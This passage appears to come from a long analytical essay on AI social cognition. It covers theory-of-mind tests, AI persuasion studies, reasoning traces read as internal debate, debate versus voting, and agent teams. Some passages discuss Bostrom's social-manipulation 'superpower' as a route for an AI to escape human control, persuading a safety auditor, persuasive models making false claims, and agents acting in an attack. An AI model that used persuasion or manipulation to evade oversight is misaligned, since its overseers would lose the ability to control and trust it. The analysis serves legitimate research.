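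*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title. For established benchmarks, it relies on scores that others had published for slightly older models, because testing newer ones would have cost too much.

In the newest results, the four leading models averaged about 60% on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions with extended thinking, compared with 20% without it. This suggests that reasoning helps, as one would expect if following nested beliefs is mostly a matter of keeping track of who saw what. A model that can write this down is less likely to lose track. The results don't show that reasoning would help a model notice that someone is embarrassed.

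### A general factor in models' scores

If perspective taking comes with general ability, models that do well on other tests should also do well on social ones. Researchers have applied factor analysis, the method used to identify the g factor in people, to language models' scores. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on both.

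Neither analysis included a separate set of social tests, so neither can show whether social ability belongs to the general factor. Across the nine models that Gong, Li and colleagues tested, the correlations between the three theory-of-mind tests, calculated from the published scores, are 0.42, 0.57 and 0.72. These figures show roughly how well the tests agree, but without scores on non-social tests for comparison, they can't show whether perspective taking is a separate ability in models. Nine models from three developers would be too few to show that anyway.

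Training data also makes a general factor hard to interpret. Most models learn from much the same text and differ mainly in how much of it they have learned and how well. Pupils with more years of school know more French and more chemistry, but this doesn't mean that the two subjects require the same ability. Similarly, a bigger model might have learned more about both proofs and jealousy from separate parts of its training data. A general factor would appear in both cases, even if no single ability produced it.

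Many models are also modified versions of the same original, so they are not independent cases, much like related species. If the training data contains a test's questions, a model may score well only because it has memorized the answers. This is a particular problem for the story of Sally and her marble, which appears in many textbooks and articles.

### Social cognition among ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses research on human psychology to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Social cognition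 includes reading social cues, theory of mind, and skills such as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the framework, including Shane Legg, whose 2007 formula for intelligence with Hutter contained only one agent. Developers would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The result would be a profile of ten scores, each giving the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but worse with people than most adults would have an obvious dip in its profile, and the researchers expect such a system to struggle with some real-world tasks.

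This framework puts problem solving and social cognition side by side, but the division is a practical choice based on human research, not a discovery about machines. Burnell and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point and acknowledge that good tests are scarce in some areas, including social cognition. The framework treats both faculties as composites, which suggests a useful way to investigate failures. When a model loses track of who saw the key being moved, the cause may be poor memory or attention, and improving those would also help it with a long proof.

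### What would count as perspective taking

*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes four misconceptions among people who build AI systems. One is that humans have a theory-of-mind module, so machines should have one too. A review of 40 brain studies, cited in the paper, found that theory-of-mind tasks activate many regions, which vary from task to task.

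Not every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind. People rely mostly on habit. If a colleague asks you to open a window, you will probably just do it, and think about her reasons only if you notice that she is sitting closer to it than you. Programs can also do well by learning patterns. In Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, a model that had learned statistically from human games did about as well as one that explicitly reasoned about its partner's beliefs.

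They also reject the assumption that all theory of mind is the same. People find it easier to understand those who resemble them, and an AI system has neither a human body nor human needs. The last misconception is that current systems already have theory of mind. Children who pass the standard tests also tend to reach other milestones in their social development, so the tests are informative about children. Nobody has established a similar connection for language models.

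Van der Meulen and colleagues distinguish between what an agent does and the mechanism behind it. Someone who holds a door open may be thinking about what the person behind them wants or acting out of habit, and an observer can't tell which. Moore and colleagues similarly distinguish between associative theory of mind, which connects cues with behaviour, and causal theory of mind, which treats beliefs and desires as causes that one can change. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), recent results suggest that models can pass current tests without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states.

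A more convincing demonstration would therefore require the model to answer correctly whether the bag is transparent or opaque. The model would also have to notice when it didn't know what someone wanted, ask, and act on the answer, with a partner unlike any in its training data. People don't always manage all this either, so a fair test would compare the model with people under the same conditions.

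Riemer and colleagues reply that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, and that it makes no practical difference whether a system that predicts people well has an explicit model of their minds. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. This is the right standard for questions about power, because a machine that reliably gets its way in negotiations is powerful whether or not it understands anyone.

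How a model achieves good performance affects how well that performance will extend to new situations. Suppose a negotiating system has learned that buyers who hesitate usually want a lower price. It will do well until it meets a buyer who hesitates because she has found a mistake in the contract. A system that took account of what she was reading could correct the mistake without lowering the price.

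## AI persuasion of people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats social skill as one of several strategically important skills. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book, he lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Social manipulation would help it win supporters, escape human control and steer what people do. An AI might be strong in some of these and weak in others, but it could use one to acquire another. For example, an AI that was good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. A participant in the guide's discussion added that a superhuman manipulator could, conversely, get human researchers to improve it.

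Bostrom defines an AI's superpowers relative to the abilities of other agents. A machine would have the social manipulation superpower if it could influence people much better than other people can, whether or not it understood them.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

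The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
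| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point could have been chance. The largest estimated effect among the 275 people in the first two experiments was four points below the AI average.

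In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen human canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable.

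The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. Canvassers usually talk instead of typing, and the software prevented everyone from pasting in prepared text and human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to a friend or a doctor.

Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

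So AI has achieved superhuman influence in one kind of conversation, but this is well short of Bostrom's superpower. Someone who changes a rating on a survey gives up nothing, and a donor in the experiment gave up less than a pound. To escape human control, an AI might have to persuade a trained employee to risk their job by breaking a rule, and keep that person's trust for months.

### Speed and volume

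The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjustment for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was small enough to be due to chance.

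This is good evidence that the AI needed its volume to win, but it doesn't prove that the claims alone made it persuasive. The limit changed the speed, length and content of the messages all at once. It lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how understood they felt by about 7. A short message has less room for facts and for responding to what someone has just said. The donations are even harder to attribute to volume, because earlier research by some of the same people found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

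### Scale, training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier and larger study, separately tested several things that might make a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The table gives the estimated effect of each change, in points on the same kind of scale.

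| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
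| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text. That difference changed persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Adding the second model also made a small version of Llama at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Developers can therefore add some persuasiveness separately from general capability, which fits Bostrom's view of social manipulation as a skill that an AI could acquire.

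*Artificial Influence* (2023) had anticipated this method, comparing it to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to work. It also predicted that AI would benefit from never getting tired of a conversation, an advantage that requires no insight into the listener. Whether choosing among replies requires such insight is less clear. The second model in the 2025 study used the conversation so far to predict how a listener's opinion would change, which makes it a model of the listener in a purely predictive sense.

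The two prompts that relied most on the listener did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. One prompt was to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks open questions and listens without judging. The other was to connect the argument to the listener's moral values. The experiment doesn't show whether these techniques matter less than canvassers believe, at least in text, or whether the models were bad at them.

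Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its prompt asked for facts and evidence. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

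### Knowing who is listening

If persuasion depended heavily on understanding the individual, information about that person should help a lot. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues sometimes gave the models the listener's starting opinion and stated reasons for it, and in some versions also age, party and other personal details. They report that this added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5.

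A smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show a much larger effect. In it, 900 people debated a topic such as school uniforms with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant came to agree more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a person who lacked it. Those odds, 1.81 to 1, mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Human debaters with the information did no better than those without it.

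These figures compare GPT-4 with people. Measuring the effect of the information itself requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, and the original paper reported a significant difference there too. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% fall to a 128% rise.

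The two studies are therefore compatible. Tailoring may help considerably in some debates even if it helps only slightly on average, as the much larger study found. Salvi and colleagues' result also counts against attributing AI persuasion entirely to how much the AI writes. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents, so its advantage must have come from what it said or how it said it.

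### Effect and understanding

Most experiments can't show whether a model persuades by understanding people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they almost always measure the outcome, not the psychological process behind it. Listeners' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring that process. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on everything else, perhaps because it had convinced them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other conversations about charity in which changing a model's style affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations.

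A simple calculation shows how volume can replace understanding. Suppose that each claim has the same independent chance of changing a listener's mind. The chance that at least one claim succeeds is:

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of persuading the listener, and one successful claim is enough, a persuader who makes 12 claims succeeds 46% of the time, and one who makes 37 succeeds 85% of the time. A persuader who knew the listener well enough to raise the chance per claim to 15% would succeed 86% of the time with 12 claims. Success rates alone therefore do not distinguish a persuader who understands the listener from one who makes three times as many claims.

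Hackenburg and colleagues offer this as one of three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim might instead add a little to the overall effect, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between the three. Under any of them, an AI could be superhumanly persuasive with an ordinary understanding of its listeners, or very little.

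To persuade someone, claims have to be relevant to them, and a fact that answers one person's worry may mean nothing to another. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, possibly because it could respond to objections. The small benefit from personal information is consistent with relevance mattering, because a model without that information could still read everything the listener wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a large study in which personalisation alone could do worse than a simple baseline, but became highly effective when it guided how the model presented statistics.

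This objection is right that persuasion involves some modelling of the listener, but it doesn't show how much. A fact can be relevant to the subject or to the person. A model can argue for cheaper trains using general information about fares and subsidies, but to mention the discount for carers, it has to use the fact that this listener looks after her father. Conversations also contain more text than a 200-word message, so part of their advantage could again come from volume.

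Researchers could separate the two kinds of relevance by giving each listener the claims a model chose for someone else with the same starting opinion. If those claims worked just as well, the model's reading of the individual would have added nothing. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar test using written appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. A mismatch therefore seems to have a more reliable effect than a good match, though a mismatched appeal may put people off just because it is obviously meant for someone else.

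The experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which o3 had to reveal the right facts to change someone's choice, give the clearest evidence that a persuader can succeed with little understanding of the target. When people played the target and o3 couldn't see what they knew or wanted, it succeeded in 51% of games while asking only 0.4 questions per game about their knowledge or values. Human persuaders asked 1.6 and succeeded in 34%, though that difference in success could be chance. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3's messages would have persuaded their strictly rational program in only 2% of these games. The figure for human persuaders was also 2%, so people weren't choosing their facts very precisely either. The human targets volunteered information, and some may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

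Knowing the listener seemed to help o3 when it had to change people's real preferences. Its success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see their answers to a survey about their values. But the 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers put back games they had excluded.

Moore and colleagues expect people to be better than models like o3 at persuading listeners who think arguments through, but they have not tested this. Their closest experiment used a program that ignored rhetoric as the listener. When persuaders had to ask what the program knew and valued, people persuaded it in 29% of games and o3 in 6%. An auditor deciding whether an AI system is safe ought to behave more like that program than like someone chatting about policy in a paid survey, so persuading the auditor may require more understanding than the donation experiment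 did. These experiments used a version of o3 from April 2025, and newer models may be better at finding out what a guarded listener thinks.

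## Debate inside a model and among many agents

In the persuasion experiments, one AI model at a time talked to one listener. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay for *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) focus on what many agents could do together. They call the idea of a single machine improving itself until it far surpasses humanity "almost certainly wrong" and expect the next large rise in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents.

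According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, many leaders of AI companies think AI is beginning to speed up its own development, although people still choose the research goals and check the results.

### From primate groups to societies of agents

Evans and colleagues begin with history, arguing that earlier "intelligence explosions" created new social units of thought instead of upgrading individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into lasting institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how they served the economy, but the system he worked in was, in its effects, more intelligent than he was.

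Their next premise is that language models learned from the record of human communication, and so acquired social intelligence rather than abstract reasoning. Their last premise is that good reasoning is a conversation, and that reasoning models learned to reason this way on their own. They conclude that developers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building agents.

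The claim about primates is contested, since the larger comparisons of species described earlier linked brain size more consistently to diet or home range than to group size. Even if the claim is true, it fits their argument badly, because the social brain hypothesis explains why individual brains grew, and a bigger brain is an upgrade to the individual.

The later examples fit better, but they come from a time when organisation was the only thing people could improve quickly. Nobody in Sumer could give a scribe a larger memory or make a thousand copies of him. AI developers can improve both the individual model and the way models work together, so history is a poor guide to which will matter more.

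A language model could learn solitary skills from text that people wrote for one another, so the social origin of its training data doesn't show that its skills are social. That leaves the conversations inside reasoning models as the main new evidence.

### Conversation in reasoning traces

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out a long text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied these traces. Evans and Agüera y Arcas are also co-authors, so their essay relies largely on their own research. The team gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models not trained to reason this way. One of the four was DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1.

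Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the traces and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, switching to another viewpoint, disagreeing ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling opposed views. The researchers compared the share of traces that showed each behaviour more than once, adjusting for the problem and trace length. R1's share was 35 percentage points higher than V3's for questions and answers, 21 points higher for switches of viewpoint and 19 points higher for reconciliation. R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

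To measure the diversity of perspectives, Gemini estimated how many voices each trace contained. It filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described that voice's expertise and assigned every word in the trace to a voice. In one chemistry trace it found five voices, including a skeptical checker with low agreeableness. The voices in the reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in expertise and in four of the five personality traits than those in the other models' traces, but less in conscientiousness.

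The researchers tested this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimate of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many voices Gemini would find in the notes of one person thinking alone. For example, a chemist might correct herself by writing "but this is cyclohexadiene, not benzene", and Gemini might mistake the correction for a second person's.

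Two sets of experiments tested whether the conversational style improves reasoning. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of text. The team chose a feature that is active at words expressing surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". About 66% of its activity occurs in conversations. They amplified this feature in a small model trained to imitate R1 while the model played Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

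Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature amplified, the model used all four conversational behaviours more often and checked its results about six more times per problem.

In the second set, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, another small model, on the same game, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to ask more questions and raise more objections, although the reward did not depend on either.

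They then compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. One copy first learned from dialogues in which two to four characters solved Countdown problems, and another learned from monologues about the same problems. Early in the training that followed, the first copy was right 38% of the time and the second 28%. The gap was wider with Llama-3.2-3B, where the scores were 40% and 18%. Qwen with no preparation eventually caught up with the copy that had learned from dialogues.

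### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Junsol Kim and colleagues connect these results with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011. Mercier and Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others and evaluate others' arguments. This would explain why people are good at defending what they already believe and bad at finding its flaws. They are more critical of other people's arguments, so in a discussion they can catch one another's mistakes.

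A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s shows how much discussion can help. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that could disprove the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many people pick A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

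In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. At the individual rate, about 40% of the groups would have contained someone who could solve it alone, so discussion seems to have done more than spread an answer that one member already had. The samples were small, but the difference is very large. The result supports the claim that people reason better together, at least about problems whose solution is easy to explain, but it doesn't show that reasoning evolved for this purpose.

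A lone reasoner could get some of the same benefit by criticizing its own answer, but the criticism would come from the same mind that produced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes degeneration of thought, in which a model that reflects on its own answer becomes more confident in it even when it is wrong. A second agent arguing the other side can interrupt this. If reasoning models have learned to generate a convincing opponent internally, they may have found a solution that takes less computation.

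### Simulated critics or ordinary checking

When a model writes "Wait, that can't be right," it might be simulating a critic or checking its own work in the words people use to check theirs, since human writing contains many examples of both.

The comparison of dialogues and monologues doesn't separate these possibilities. In the example dialogue from Junsol Kim and colleagues, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32 and start again. The example monologue goes straight to the right answer and confirms it. Training a model on such dialogues therefore also gives it more examples of mistakes and recoveries. A fairer comparison would use monologues in which one person makes the same mistakes and corrects them.

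An earlier experiment suggests that such monologues could work well. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues prepared Llama-3.2-3B for the same game with examples of a single reasoner who checked results and backtracked. The model then improved far more during training than it had without the examples, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

The steering result has a similar weakness. When the researchers amplified random conversational features, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than when they amplified random non-conversational ones. Most of the jump from 27% to 55% therefore seems specific to the surprise feature, which may help by making the model stop and look again. A person working alone who spots a mistake and says "Oh!" also stops and looks again. In the team's statistical analysis, the checking and planning behaviours they counted account for less than a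 quarter of the gain. The rest could come from simulated conversation or from anything else the feature does.

Arguing also differs from perspective taking. The Sally-Anne test requires recognizing that Sally didn't see her marble move. In a reasoning trace, all the voices have access to the same text, so even a lively internal argument could involve very little theory of mind. If dialogue training did build social cognition, a model trained on Countdown dialogues should also do better on false-belief tasks than one trained on equally self-critical monologues.

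The text may not accurately record how the model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In another study, between 30% and 60% of the steps in models' traces had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's group argues more generally against treating traces as human-like reasoning in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told Quanta that models reason as a human would and that one well-known set of negative results came from a quirk of obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily settle this for the strongest systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic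 do not publish their models' raw traces.

These findings make it risky to infer a society from how a trace reads. A blog post, *The Delusional Turn in AI Interpretability*, goes further, calling the claim a fundamental misunderstanding of how transformers, the networks behind language models, work. That seems too dismissive, because when the steering experiment changed the model's internal activity, its accuracy changed too.

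Junsol Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues claim more when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like R1, but the evidence for R1 itself is a statistical association. The experiments tested much smaller models on a number game and on spotting false headlines, and nobody outside the team seems to have repeated them.

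### Majority votes

Separate agents can disagree in earnest, since each may start from a different answer. But a group can also beat its members without any discussion. Suppose five solvers work alone on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is:

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{5-k}=0.346+0.259+0.078\approx 0.68$$

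Here $k$ is the number of solvers who are right, and $\binom{5}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose them from the five. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five are right. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, even if no solver knows the others exist. With 25 solvers, the majority is right 85% of the time.

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), which applies Mercier and Sperber's theory to AI, suggests that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. If the group decides by majority vote, this depends on how accurate the agents are and whether they make the same mistakes. If five agents each have a 40% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more agents lowers that figure. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better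 than one agent. This is a serious problem for copies of one AI model, which learned from the same data and tend to fail on the same problems.

### Debate compared with voting

In a typical AI debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote decides the result. Any improvement over a single copy could come from the discussion or the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two in *Debate or Vote* by also counting the votes before any discussion. The table gives the average accuracy of five agents on seven tests, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense.

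| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, all agents see all answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of the same debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone did better than debate, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, the whole advantage of voting came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two had almost equal averages. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

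Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent treats each answer it reads as one more piece of evidence:

$$p_t=\frac{a+c}{n+m}$$

- $a$ is the weight the agent already gives to the right answer, out of a total weight of $n$.
- $m$ is the number of answers it reads in this round, and $c$ is how many of them are right.
- $p_t$ is its confidence in the right answer after the round.

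Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 out of 10 on the right answer and therefore answers correctly 60% of the time. An agent that reads five answers will see three right ones on average, so its average confidence afterwards is (6 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5), which is still 60%. In a single debate, its confidence may rise to 73% if all five answers are right or fall to 40% if none are. Discussion changes individual agents' confidence without making them more accurate on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round.

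The agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, whereas the students with Wason's cards considered the reasons. Discussion succeeded where a majority vote would almost always have failed, because fewer than 1% of groups of five would have had a majority for the right answer beforehand. The theorem therefore explains why debate fails when agents follow the majority, but it doesn't show that debate must fail among agents who can recognise a good argument.

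One experiment shows how much such agents could gain. The researchers used the correct answers to make each agent keep its answer once it was right. Qwen's average then rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote. In most subjects nobody can supply this help, but in mathematics a proof checker such as Lean comes close.

Later results are mixed. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) reports results for a much smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Debate beat voting on arithmetic by 72% to 59% but lost on common sense by 64% to 69%. The larger Qwen had the opposite result on arithmetic, so the effect of debate depends on the model as well as the subject.

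*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among ten agents with having each agent review its own answer alone. With a small reasoning model, the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell from 75% to 73% under debate and stayed at 75% under solitary review. On another test, that share fell from 93% to 91% under debate and rose to 94% under review, although debate improved the group's final answers. The differences are small, but they suggest that agents sometimes abandon the only right answer. The reasoning model changed its answers in at most about 6% of cases, compared with 42% to 90% for similar-sized models without reasoning training, so newer models may be much less likely to switch to the majority's answer.

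Giving agents different roles may help more than having identical agents debate. When Choi and colleagues told Qwen agents to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, debate scored 84% on medical questions and voting scored 82%. But on school mathematics, with a similar mix of roles, two-round debate scored 80% and voting scored 94%. All these agents were the same model with different instructions, so they had the same knowledge and probably many of the same blind spots.

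### Tasks that gain from a team

Answering exam questions is a narrow test of teamwork, because every agent works on the whole problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks with many steps, in which agents have to search for information or use software. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In the other three, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents discussed the task among themselves, or both. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

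The table gives the change in average score compared with a single agent, for the least and most successful kinds of team on five of the six tests.

| Task | Least successful team | Most successful team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

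On the sixth test, which involved typing commands to operate a computer, separate agents gained 2% and a team with a coordinator lost 19%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide usefully. An agent has to look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and press a button, which a single agent did in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

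Yubin Kim and colleagues report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. However, one kind of team improved slightly on the office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%. Their formula explains only 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of held-out cases. If the tendency holds, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks on which a single agent still fails.

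The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they hide one of the main reasons for using a team, which is to get more work done in the same time. Each agent in a team got fewer steps than the single agent. A company in a hurry can instead give every agent a full budget, as OpenAI did when it put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Cost will still limit this. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. It did not measure whether the applications were any better.

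Social ability matters more here than in a vote. A single agent has everything it has read in one memory, while the members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. An agent that finds an odd figure in a company's accounts has to judge whether the coordinator already knows about it and how much to explain. That judgment is perspective taking, and a team whose members did it badly would waste messages or leave out an important fact. These experiments did not measure this ability, so they can't show how much of a team's success depends on it.

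### One superintelligence or a society

Whether a system counts as one mind or many depends partly on definitions. Yubin Kim and colleagues define a single agent as one loop of perceiving, planning and acting, run by one model, even if the model reflects on its own work. By this definition, the argument inside an R1 trace belongs to one agent, but Evans and colleagues count the same text as a society. They can therefore describe almost any advance in reasoning as social, which makes their prediction hard to refute.

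A more useful distinction is that agents in a group, unlike the voices in one reasoning trace, can work at the same time, hold different information and reach different conclusions before they communicate. Such groups already outperform single agents on work that divides well, so the first superintelligence could plausibly be a group, which is what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Groups can also form without a plan, as hundreds of OpenAI agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

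Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single supermind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But even if they are right that superintelligence will take the form of a group, rules for individual models would still matter, because the group could consist of copies of one model, and a fault in that model would be present in every copy.

The same problem affects their proposal for keeping AI under control. They want AI systems to check one another the way courts and government departments do. A labour department's AI, for example, could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. Like a majority vote, this works only if the systems make different mistakes. If the department and the company use the same model, the department's AI may miss the bias it is supposed to find.

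## AI trained alone and AI trained among others

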